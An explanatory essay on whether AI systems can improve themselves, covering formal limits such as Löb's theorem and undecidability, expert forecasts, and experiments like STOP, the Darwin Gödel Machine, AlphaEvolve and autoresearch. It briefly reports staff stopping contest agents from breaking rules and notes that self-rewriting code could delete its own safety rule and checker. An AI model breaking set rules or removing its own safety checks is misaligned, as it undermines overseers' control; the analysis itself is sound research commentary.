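An agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic. Let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 extends T1 in the same way, and so on.

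| Generation | System it uses | Strongest system in the series it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T3 | T2 |
| 2 | T2 | T1 |
| 3 | T1 | T0 |
| 4 | T0 | none |

The lost axioms might make little difference to the agents' everyday work, but the agents eventually become unable to approve further successors. Starting from T1000 would allow a thousand more generations. The number would still be fixed at the start, whereas open-ended improvement has no fixed stopping point.

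The obstacle also makes the Gödel machine less reassuring. Schmidhuber's theorem guarantees that a rewrite is good if the machine finds the required proof, but not that such a proof exists when the rewrite replaces the proof searcher.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial formal solutions to the obstacle. Limits on memory and time don't remove it on their own, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources. Giving up certainty is more promising. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch results on such approval for agents that maximise expected utility. The results use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best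 overall policy in advance and does not reconsider it after each observation.

People who build AI systems have the simpler option of testing the successor. They can give two models the same problems and compare their answers. Löb's theorem doesn't limit what they can learn this way, because it applies to what a system can prove about its own proofs.

### No procedure can recognise every improvement

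Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can correctly determine, for every proposed rewrite, whether it is an improvement. Their proof assumes that the standard for improvement depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs meet it while others don't.

No method can determine, for every program, whether it meets the standard. Given a program G that meets it and any other program H, we can write a new program that first runs H and then, if H finishes, behaves exactly like G. If H never finishes, the new program never does anything, and we can assume that doing nothing falls short of the standard. So the new program meets the standard exactly when H finishes. A method that could judge every program could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

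The theorem still allows a method that sometimes answers "don't know" to be right every time it gives a verdict, and such a method may give one in most of the cases that matter. The theorem also concerns what a program would do with unlimited time. If the standard is performance within a fixed number of steps, a machine can check by running the program for that many steps, which is how Zhang and colleagues get around their own result. Schmidhuber similarly argues that infinite ranges of cases are irrelevant to a machine that will meet only a limited number of events in its life. However, a program may pass a fixed-length test and fail one step later. Human programmers face the same uncertainty and have still improved software for decades.

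Zhang and colleagues show that every part of their introspective programs can be rewritten. A safety rule stored in the code could therefore be removed, along with any code that checks for it. They conclude that only something outside the program, such as hardware or a human institution, can guarantee that the rule survives.

### Can a closed system learn anything new?

Another argument holds that a machine cut off from the world can't improve much, because computation creates almost no information. We can measure the information in a machine by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose a machine with no inputs and no source of randomness rewrites itself repeatedly. We can recreate any later version from just the original machine and the number of rewrites. Writing the number one million takes about 20 bits, so the millionth version contains at most about 20 bits more than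 the original, plus a small overhead. The billionth version contains at most about 30 bits more, plus the same overhead. Zhang and colleagues cite Mahoney (2010) for a logarithmic limit on growth of this kind.

The arithmetic is correct, but information in this sense is different from skill. The rules of Go fit on a page, and they determine perfect play, because a computer with enough time could work through every possible game. A perfect player therefore contains hardly any more information than the rules, yet someone who has just read the rules plays badly. A program that plays against itself turns the rules into skill by computation, since the rules determine who won each game and the program can favour the moves that led to wins. A machine can also gain information without gaining skill, for example by storing the results of coin flips, which adds one bit per flip.

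Self-play cannot supply facts that don't follow from what the machine already has, such as whether a new drug works or what the machine's users want. Much of AI research does not need such facts. An experiment that trains a small network on existing data is a computation, and the code and data determine its result. A closed laboratory could therefore learn a lot about how to train networks, but it would need an evaluator nearly as dependable as the rules of Go, because models can get worse when they train on their own unfiltered output. No leading AI company is a closed system, because its models keep receiving new data, new problems and reactions from users.

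### Physical limits

In a survey of self-improving software, Yampolskiy (2015) lists limits on computation among the restrictions on recursive self-improvement. One of these limits follows from mathematics alone. A memory of fixed size can hold only a finite number of programs, so for any given goal, at least one of them is as good as or better than all the others. A machine that reached such a program could get better at that goal only by adding memory.

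Physics also limits speed. According to quantum mechanics, a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, even if all its mass became energy for computing. Suppose a kilogram of hardware performs 10^16 today. Its speed would need to double only about 115 times to reach the limit, which would take about 115 years at one doubling a year.

No machine with finite resources can literally improve "with no fixed stopping point." In practice, the phrase has to mean improvement that continues far beyond the present, to a level nobody can specify in advance. Physical limits do not make such improvement unlikely.

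### What testing can guarantee

A machine that can't prove its changes are improvements can test them, and learning theory gives some idea of how far to trust the results. Suppose it tests N candidate versions on n problems drawn at random from the kind of work it is meant to do. If the candidates were fixed in advance, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured score is within √(ln(40N) / 2n) of its true value.

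Each candidate that a self-improving machine tests depends on which earlier ones passed. If each round of testing ends in a pass or a fail, k rounds can lead to about 2^k different candidates, and the formula has to allow for all of them.

| What the machine tests | Number of problems | Guaranteed margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1,000 | 4.3 |
| A million candidates, fixed in advance | 1,000 | 9.4 |
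| 1,000 rounds, each depending on earlier results | 1,000 | 59 |
| 1,000 rounds, each depending on earlier results | 40,000 | 9.3 |

With 1,000 problems and 1,000 rounds, the guarantee is useless. To keep the margin steady, the number of problems has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so certifying improvements forever would require an endless supply of new test problems. These are worst-case figures, and a machine might go on improving long after the guarantee had lapsed, but nobody could tell from the old tests alone.

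Something similar happens when a machine redesigns the way it learns. Learning theory can guarantee that a certain number of examples will be enough to learn well, whatever the source of the data, only if the models the learner chooses from are limited in the variety of patterns they can fit. A machine that can remove this limit by modifying itself loses the guarantee. It may still learn well, since large neural networks usually perform well on new examples even though they can fit almost any pattern, including random noise.

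None of these theorems can be evidence that open-ended self-improvement is getting closer, because they were as true in the 1950s as they are now. They are more useful for judging people's claims. For example, no company could keep a promise to prove that every future rewrite, whatever it is, will be an improvement. A company could report a long run of tested improvements without contradicting any theorem, but the report would raise the question of where the new tests came from.

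## Do researchers agree on how to build such a machine?

The theorems don't rule out a machine that improves itself by trial and testing, but researchers disagree about how to build one. The leading companies are betting on language models that do AI research. Some well-known researchers think something else is needed first, and they don't agree on what.

### The rival routes

The companies' plan is to make language models so good at AI research that they can build their own successors. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described this plan in Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He described a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help produce the next generation faster. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. He said AI could not speed up some parts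 of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and training time, but he found it very hard to see how closing the loop could take longer than a few years.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared the stage and was less sure. He said it "remains to be seen" whether the loop can close without a human in it. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because their results are easy to verify, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. He also thought that models could solve existing problems but could not yet come up with the question or the hypothesis. In another talk that week, reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026), Hassabis guessed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI with all the cognitive abilities of people, needs "one or two more breakthroughs".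 The gaps he named were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning.

In August 2026, people still chose the research goals and checked the results, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Self-improvement may not need the breakthroughs on Hassabis's list. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argues that big ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come along only occasionally, and that the rest of AI research is mostly routine. Researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and make it bigger again. Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks machines that can do the routine work could still improve themselves, though more slowly.

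*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives this some support. It attributes most past gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level, to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. But the field also had occasional large changes, and nobody has measured how far the small ones would go alone.

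A second route starts from reinforcement learning. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data is reaching its limits. They want agents that learn throughout their lives from the consequences of their own actions. Companies already do part of this when they train models on problems with checkable answers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues say the key question is how widely this method works. It suits AI research, where an agent can quickly test whether a change helped. In biology, the feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive.

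A third approach is evolutionary search. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, proposed in 2019 that a single search should look for better network designs, better learning rules and new training problems all at once. It is hard to tell which of the search's new finds are worth keeping. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, avoids this difficulty by working only on problems whose solutions can be scored automatically. A language model proposes changes to a program, and the system builds on the versions that score best. Genewein and colleagues credit it with faster methods for multiplying matrices and improvements to chip circuits.

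Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the companies' plan. Kahn reports that LeCun thinks language models will never reach humanlike intelligence because they lack a "world model" that predicts the effects of actions. His new company aims to learn such models from video. Other critics of learning from text doubt that video is enough. In a report by AAAI (2025), a leading scientific association for AI, the chapter on robots and other embodied systems argues that an agent can't learn how to act by passively watching video and has to interact with the world.

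LeCun also said at Davos that he could not imagine building agents without this ability to predict consequences. Chan and colleagues report that agents now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Either language models have learned to predict consequences well enough for software, or the work doesn't require it. LeCun's objection is more convincing for household robots than for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

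These routes overlap more than their supporters' disagreements suggest. AlphaEvolve, for example, is an evolutionary search that uses language models trained partly with reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current approach, which add components to it, from "paradigm shifts", which replace it. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that today's methods will not reach human-level AGI, even with extra reasoning time and tools. They say these methods lack nearly unlimited context or working memory, continual learning, and sound decision-making in interactive environments. They expect researchers to add some of these within the current paradigm, but can't rule out that some problems will require a new one.

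Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to a superintelligence more capable than large human organisations: scaling, paradigm shifts, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. All four could advance in parallel. Recursive improvement could work in three ways. AI systems might write better code and designs for their successors, produce proofs, tools and other data that later models learn from, or divide work among specialists and reinvest what they save. The result could be anything from explosive growth to progress that soon fades. They consider evaluation one of the most plausible obstacles, because nobody knows how to build tests of general ability that keep working once machines surpass people.

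The people behind these routes can share a forecast even when they disagree about how to build such a machine. Chan and colleagues include Clune, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Andrew Barto, who founded modern reinforcement learning with Sutton. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

### What the surveys asked

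In a survey of 475 people for the AAAI report, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI, as van der Weij noted in a forum post. This is the best-known figure on the current approach. About 67% of the sample were academics and 19% worked in companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, so the 76% may also be based on fewer than 475 answers.

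The result is also less relevant than it was. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before any of today's leading models existed. At that time, "scaling" mostly meant more data and larger networks. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have since begun to use more computing than the first stage. Someone could have answered "unlikely" in 2025 and still expect the methods of 2026 to succeed.

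*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) includes a question closer to self-improvement, which the research group AI Impacts asked in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents judged the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In all three years, the median respondent put the chance that this was broadly correct at 41–60%, with 299 people answering in 2023. However, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after reaching human level.

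We can learn little from the steadiness of these answers about how close machines are to open-ended self-improvement. The questions assume that machines have already reached human level, so respondents have no particular reason to change their answers as machines approach it. Answers to the survey's question about dates did change. In 2022 respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047.

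In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies and 9 academics. Seventeen described a similar progression, from AI that helps with coding to AI that does research by itself. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews.

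Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce plenty of both. One company researcher treated this ability as the threshold for self-improvement and asked whether a model could rank its own answers.

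The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so they too predate the current models. Field and colleagues sought out people who had worked on the subject instead of sampling at random, so their results are better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how many hold each view.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. During the survey, METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Even this survey predates the models released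 in autumn 2026.

### Rival dates

Public forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they predict different events. Clark's is for full automation, and he expects the first demonstration to come from a smaller model rather than a leading one. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds his estimate for 2027. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, quotes Amodei's forecast and the targets that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in October 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey that provides another estimate.

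| Who | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI could build its own successor without people | 30% by 2027, over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Amodei | Current models build the next generation autonomously | Perhaps one to two years from January 2026 |
| OpenAI | A "true automated AI researcher" | Target of March 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% by the end of the decade |
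| AI Futures Project's forecasters | AI better than people at every cognitive task | Median of 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and Altman said the company "may totally fail" to meet it. OpenAI says it met its earlier goal of an automated research intern in September 2026, though its agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October.

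Definitions don't explain the gap between the last two rows, which seems to come from who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a system that beats a highly skilled professional at 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The AI Futures Project's standard is at least as demanding in ability, since it covers every cognitive task, yet its forecasters put the date twenty years earlier. They were about right on AI test scores in 2025, but accuracy one year ahead is limited evidence about 2030.

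Opinion also changes quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, people became more sceptical in 2025 that AGI would arrive soon, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. It thinks AI had been improving gradually throughout.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they expect people and organisations to determine the pace of AI's effects. They could accept Clark's date for a machine-built successor and still reject the intelligence explosion that others expect to follow.

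### Does the lack of a recipe mean it is far off?

Many people infer that if nobody agrees on how to build a self-improving machine, it must be a long way off. One argument for this is that nobody can estimate how long continual learning will take to develop if the method doesn't exist yet, whereas engineers can estimate how long a data centre will take to build because others have built similar ones. Another is that self-improvement may need several breakthroughs. If it needs three independent ones, each with a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, the chance that all three arrive by then is only 12.5%.

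But that calculation assumes that every piece is necessary. If researchers disagree because they are pursuing alternatives, each additional route raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Four independent routes, each with a 15% chance of success by 2030, would together give a 48% chance. The actual routes are not fully independent, since they share chips, staff and methods. Still, disagreement over which route will work is no reason to expect a long wait, because only one company needs to succeed, even if its rivals doubt its approach.

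When a fire alarm sounds, everyone learns at once that it is acceptable to react. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no such signal would precede AGI, because experts would probably stay divided until almost the end. He noted that even the people who go on to build a technology can misjudge how close it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance that uranium could sustain a chain reaction at only about 10%, and in 1942 he supervised the first such reaction.

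Yudkowsky chose cases in which success came quickly, but in other cases it has not. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion energy within two decades, but there is still no commercial fusion power station. Yudkowsky's examples show that a breakthrough can come soon even when experts doubt it, which is enough for his argument, but they do not show that an early breakthrough is likely. He said that he was not claiming to know that AGI was imminent.

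Disagreement among experts is stronger evidence that self-improvement is far away if they are much more likely to disagree when it is far away than when it is close. Suppose experts would certainly disagree if it were more than ten years away, and would have an 80% chance of disagreeing if it were closer. Someone who started with even odds and then learned that experts disagreed should lower the chance that it is close only from 50% to about 44%.

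Recent experience also suggests that experts can underestimate how fast AI will progress. In late 2025 the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although a commenter pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15.

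AI research also differs from flight and fission in that the unfinished product can help with the search. Genewein and colleagues note that systems short of AGI may speed up the research that overcomes the limits of today's neural networks. This makes the lack of a recipe for AGI weaker evidence that self-improvement is far off, because a machine that automates AI research may need fewer abilities than AGI does. The exception is if the missing ability is judging which research ideas are good, because machines will then be least helpful in developing that ability.

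Agreement would not be a reliable sign that such a machine is close either. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. The AAAI report describes several "winters" that followed such over-promising, from which researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future.

Researchers' opinions are also shaped by things other than evidence. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed said that believers tend to join the leading companies, and that those companies need to impress investors. One said that a university researcher who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Even if everyone at the companies agreed on how to build such a machine, outsiders would still need to see the method work.

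After a workshop on the subject, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded, in a passage that elsiejang1 quotes, that the dispute will be hard to settle with evidence in advance because each side can explain away what it sees. People who expect fast progress can call any bottleneck temporary, and sceptics can say that the tasks machines have automated so far are unusually easy to describe and check. elsiejang1 compares this with the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier, who correctly explained an oddity in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, then wrongly tried the same explanation for Mercury.

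### Counting the missing pieces

A shrinking list of missing pieces is a better marker of progress than agreement among researchers, as the history of fission illustrates. In early 1939, a central unknown was how many neutrons each splitting atom released, since a chain reaction needs at least one of them, on average, to split another atom. Within months, teams in Paris and New York found that there were enough. Other problems remained, such as obtaining enough pure graphite and uranium. Someone keeping a list could have seen it shrink while physicists still disagreed about the outcome.

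Such lists already exist for AI. The AAAI panel's list, as The Decoder summarises it, includes long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Continual learning, memory, and planning or decision-making also appear on Hassabis's list from January 2026 and Genewein and colleagues' list from later that year, so the core of the list has not shrunk since spring 2025.

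Yet machines became far more useful for AI research over the same period. One reason is that engineers can work around a gap without closing it. For example, an agent that can't store new memories in its network can keep notes in files and consult them later. Another reason is that many of these abilities come in degrees. Genewein and colleagues say that hallucination, poor judgement of risk and several other suspected flaws have all lessened in newer models, but nobody has said how much improvement would take an item off the list. The list can also grow. Yudkowsky argued that after the next breakthrough we still won't know how many more are needed.

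Items that can be tested are more useful. One professor told Field and colleagues that a system that wrote 10,000 lines of correct code would be a real milestone. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI had helped translate a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. That doesn't prove every line was correct, but it can be compared with the professor's standard. No such comparison is possible for "creativity" and "research taste", which other interviewees thought machines lacked.

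Yudkowsky's essay describes a good way to get such items from sceptics. At a conference where panellists had said that AGI was decades away, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, they gave answers that included unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or more on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which common sense decides what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky noticed that the panellists were much more tentative about these answers than they had been about AGI.

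## What happens when existing systems are set to improve themselves?

Since the 1970s, researchers have been writing programs meant to improve themselves, so there is evidence as well as opinion. None of these programs could change everything about itself. To interpret the results, we need to know what each program could change and who or what decided whether a change was an improvement.

### Eurisko

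Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began with a program called AM, which explored mathematics by applying rules of thumb. It rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, but after a while it produced fewer and fewer interesting results. Lenat concluded that AM needed to discover new rules as well as new concepts.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, stored its rules in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so a rule could modify other rules or even itself. Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule helped produce something valuable. In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Simulated battles tested the designs overnight, and Lenat discarded the bad ideas in the mornings. The fleet won, and another Eurisko fleet won the next year under changed rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the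 credit and Eurisko 40%.

The self-modification never led to sustained improvement. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced the difficulty to how the programs stored their ideas. AM wrote each mathematical concept as a short program, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept, but the same kind of change usually broke a long rule. Eurisko avoided this by splitting rules into many short entries, but Lenat had to design that format by hand. He came to think that such programs lacked general knowledge, and spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write down common sense.

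### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Language models removed much of Eurisko's difficulty, because they can propose changes to a long program that make sense. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with an "improver", a short program that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and returns the version that scores highest. An improver is itself a piece of code, so they told it to improve itself:

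I(t) = I(t−1) applied to I(t−1)

An improver's score was the average score of the programs it produced on a test task. The language model, the task and the scoring stayed fixed.

The main task was to predict the labels of strings of ten binary digits. Each string's true label depends on whether a hidden subset of its digits contains an odd number of ones, but some of the labels in the examples given to the program are wrong. The program has to predict the true labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the language model, average accuracy started at about 61% and rose over the first few rounds.

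GPT-3.5, a weaker model, started higher, at about 65%, and then got worse. Only 3 of its 25 runs achieved a gain of at least 3%. Mixtral, an open model, also declined, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but implemented them badly. One strategy was to replace random bits of text in the code. This did little harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the longer improver, which then had to carry out the next round of improvement.

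The same loop can therefore make a system better or worse, depending on how good its changes are. The starting score did not predict which would happen, since the model that started with the higher score got worse. Someone who wants to know whether a system can improve itself has to measure that directly.

Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of GPT-4's better improvers on five tasks not used in developing it. It beat the original improver on all five, by a wide margin on some (75.1% against 21.2% on a standard logic problem) and barely on others (22.1% against 20.6% on an assignment problem). They chose a good improver for this test, so the result shows that gains can carry over to new tasks, but it doesn't show that they usually do. They did not regard STOP as full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changed. They also did not think its programs were better than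 programs experts write by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The original Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system improves a coding agent's scaffold, the program around the language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It works as follows:

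1. The archive starts with one agent. It has a language model, a command line and a simple file editor.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. Agents with higher scores are more likely to be picked, and agents that already have many working offspring are less likely.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
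5. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best agents go on to a total of 200.
6. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The selection rule in step 2 gives each agent a weight of s/(1 + n), where n is its number of working offspring and s rises with its score. If neither has offspring, an agent that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that solves a fifth. Weak agents are still picked occasionally, and some of them have strong descendants. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents.

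The language models, the selection rule and the tests stayed fixed. The tests came from two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. SWE-bench consists of real faults in Python software, and Polyglot consists of exercises in several programming languages. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14% to 38% on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

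| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row matters most for self-improvement. In that version, the agents improve, but the starting agent makes all the changes. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain was possible without recursion. The other 11 points are evidence that later agents were better at improving agents. More direct evidence is that 51% of the child agents in the full system could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made all the changes.

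The gains are smaller than they look. The system picked its best agent using the same tasks that supplied the score, so luck as well as skill affected the choice. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent on the whole benchmark instead of 50 tasks, its score fell from 38% to 30.7%, while the starting agent's score hardly changed. Also, some of the improvements were to attempt each task several times and have a model choose the best answer, which uses more computing per task.

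Zhang and colleagues then gave the evolved agents different models and different tasks.

| Agent evolved on | New model or tasks | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
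| Polyglot | SWE-bench tasks | 20.0% | 24.5% |

"Darwin Gödel Machine" concludes that the improvements generalise across models. That is fair for the SWE-bench agent, whose gain was even larger with a newer model, but it seems wrong for the Polyglot agent. The Polyglot agent gained 16.5 points on the whole benchmark with o3-mini but little more than one point with either version of Claude, which suggests that most of its changes made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

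A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would keep producing gains. They expected the fixed language model to limit how much the system could improve.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary search, improves programs other than itself, but some of those programs help train the Gemini models it runs on. The evaluator that scores each new program stays fixed during the search. The user typically supplies this evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

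Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several gains inside the company:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It had been in use for over a year.
- A piece of code that multiplies large matrices runs 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- A widely used routine in transformer models, FlashAttention, runs up to 32.5% faster.
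- Work on such low-level code takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of experts' time.

The 1% saving is a real case of an AI system speeding up the training of its own underlying model, but it is small, and such savings tend to level off. If making the matrix code 23% faster saves 1% of training time, that code must have taken up only about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than 5%. To save more, AlphaEvolve would have to speed up one part of training after another, and ten savings of 1% would cut the total by less than 10%.

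A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. Engineers regularly use AlphaEvolve to design the next generation of Google's AI chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing cache memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so we can't tell whether that saving has grown or shrunk from the original 1%.

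When a system searches quickly, more of the work also shifts to the people who define its goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules needed to guide the system to valid solutions.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy applied a similar loop to training a small language model, in a system he called "autoresearch". A coding agent edits the training program, trains the model for five minutes, and checks how well it predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the prediction improves and reverts it otherwise. According to Garry's List, the agent in the published version edits one file and never changes the one that prepares the data.

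Over two days the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together they made training 11% faster on a larger model, according to Fortune (2026). *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the changes cut the time the model took to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours. Karpathy reported that a second round cut it to 1.65 hours, after he told the agent to look for ideas in a related public project.

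People had been improving the same program by hand. The leaderboard of *nanochat*, Karpathy's project, shows training time falling from 3.04 hours in late January to 2.02 in early March. Most of that came from switching to a better dataset, which cut the time by 27%. The agent's 20 changes together cut it by less than half as much as that switch. They were useful, but the agent's search was limited to settings and code, and the biggest gain came from changing the data.

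Autoresearch is missing one step of the self-improvement loop. Its agent improves a small model, but the agent itself is a much larger model and does not change. The loop would be complete only if the same discoveries went into training the agent's successor.

A larger test followed in May. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 competed in a public contest to train a small model in as few steps as possible. Entrants could change only the training method and a few related settings. METR (2026) points out that contests like this are valuable because agents' progress can be compared with people's past progress, which is on record.

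The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours of high-end chip time. The Claude agent cut the human record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but in one session where Prime Intellect allowed only new ideas, they failed to improve on the baseline.

The Claude agent's best results in its three main sessions were 3,100, 3,040 and 2,930 steps. Between the last two sessions, people had overtaken the agents with new methods, and the agent built its record on those, so the larger second gain is not good evidence of acceleration. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it breaking the rules. Gains per round are a good marker of self-improvement only if nothing else contributes to them, and here the agents were drawing on a whole community's ideas.

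Prime Intellect calls its results a lower bound on what such agents could do, and the companies have since released stronger models. The agents also made mistakes that better models might avoid. They kept adding components and rarely tried removing any, although removing some harmful ones improved the record by about 20 steps.

### Related systems

Several related systems change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. The earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the edits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), they have made gains in more than one field. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor, changes how the system picks parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that it judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore rank highly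 if its descendants do well. The descendants' performance is closer to what matters for self-improvement than the agent's own test score, though the system can only estimate it from the descendants produced so far.

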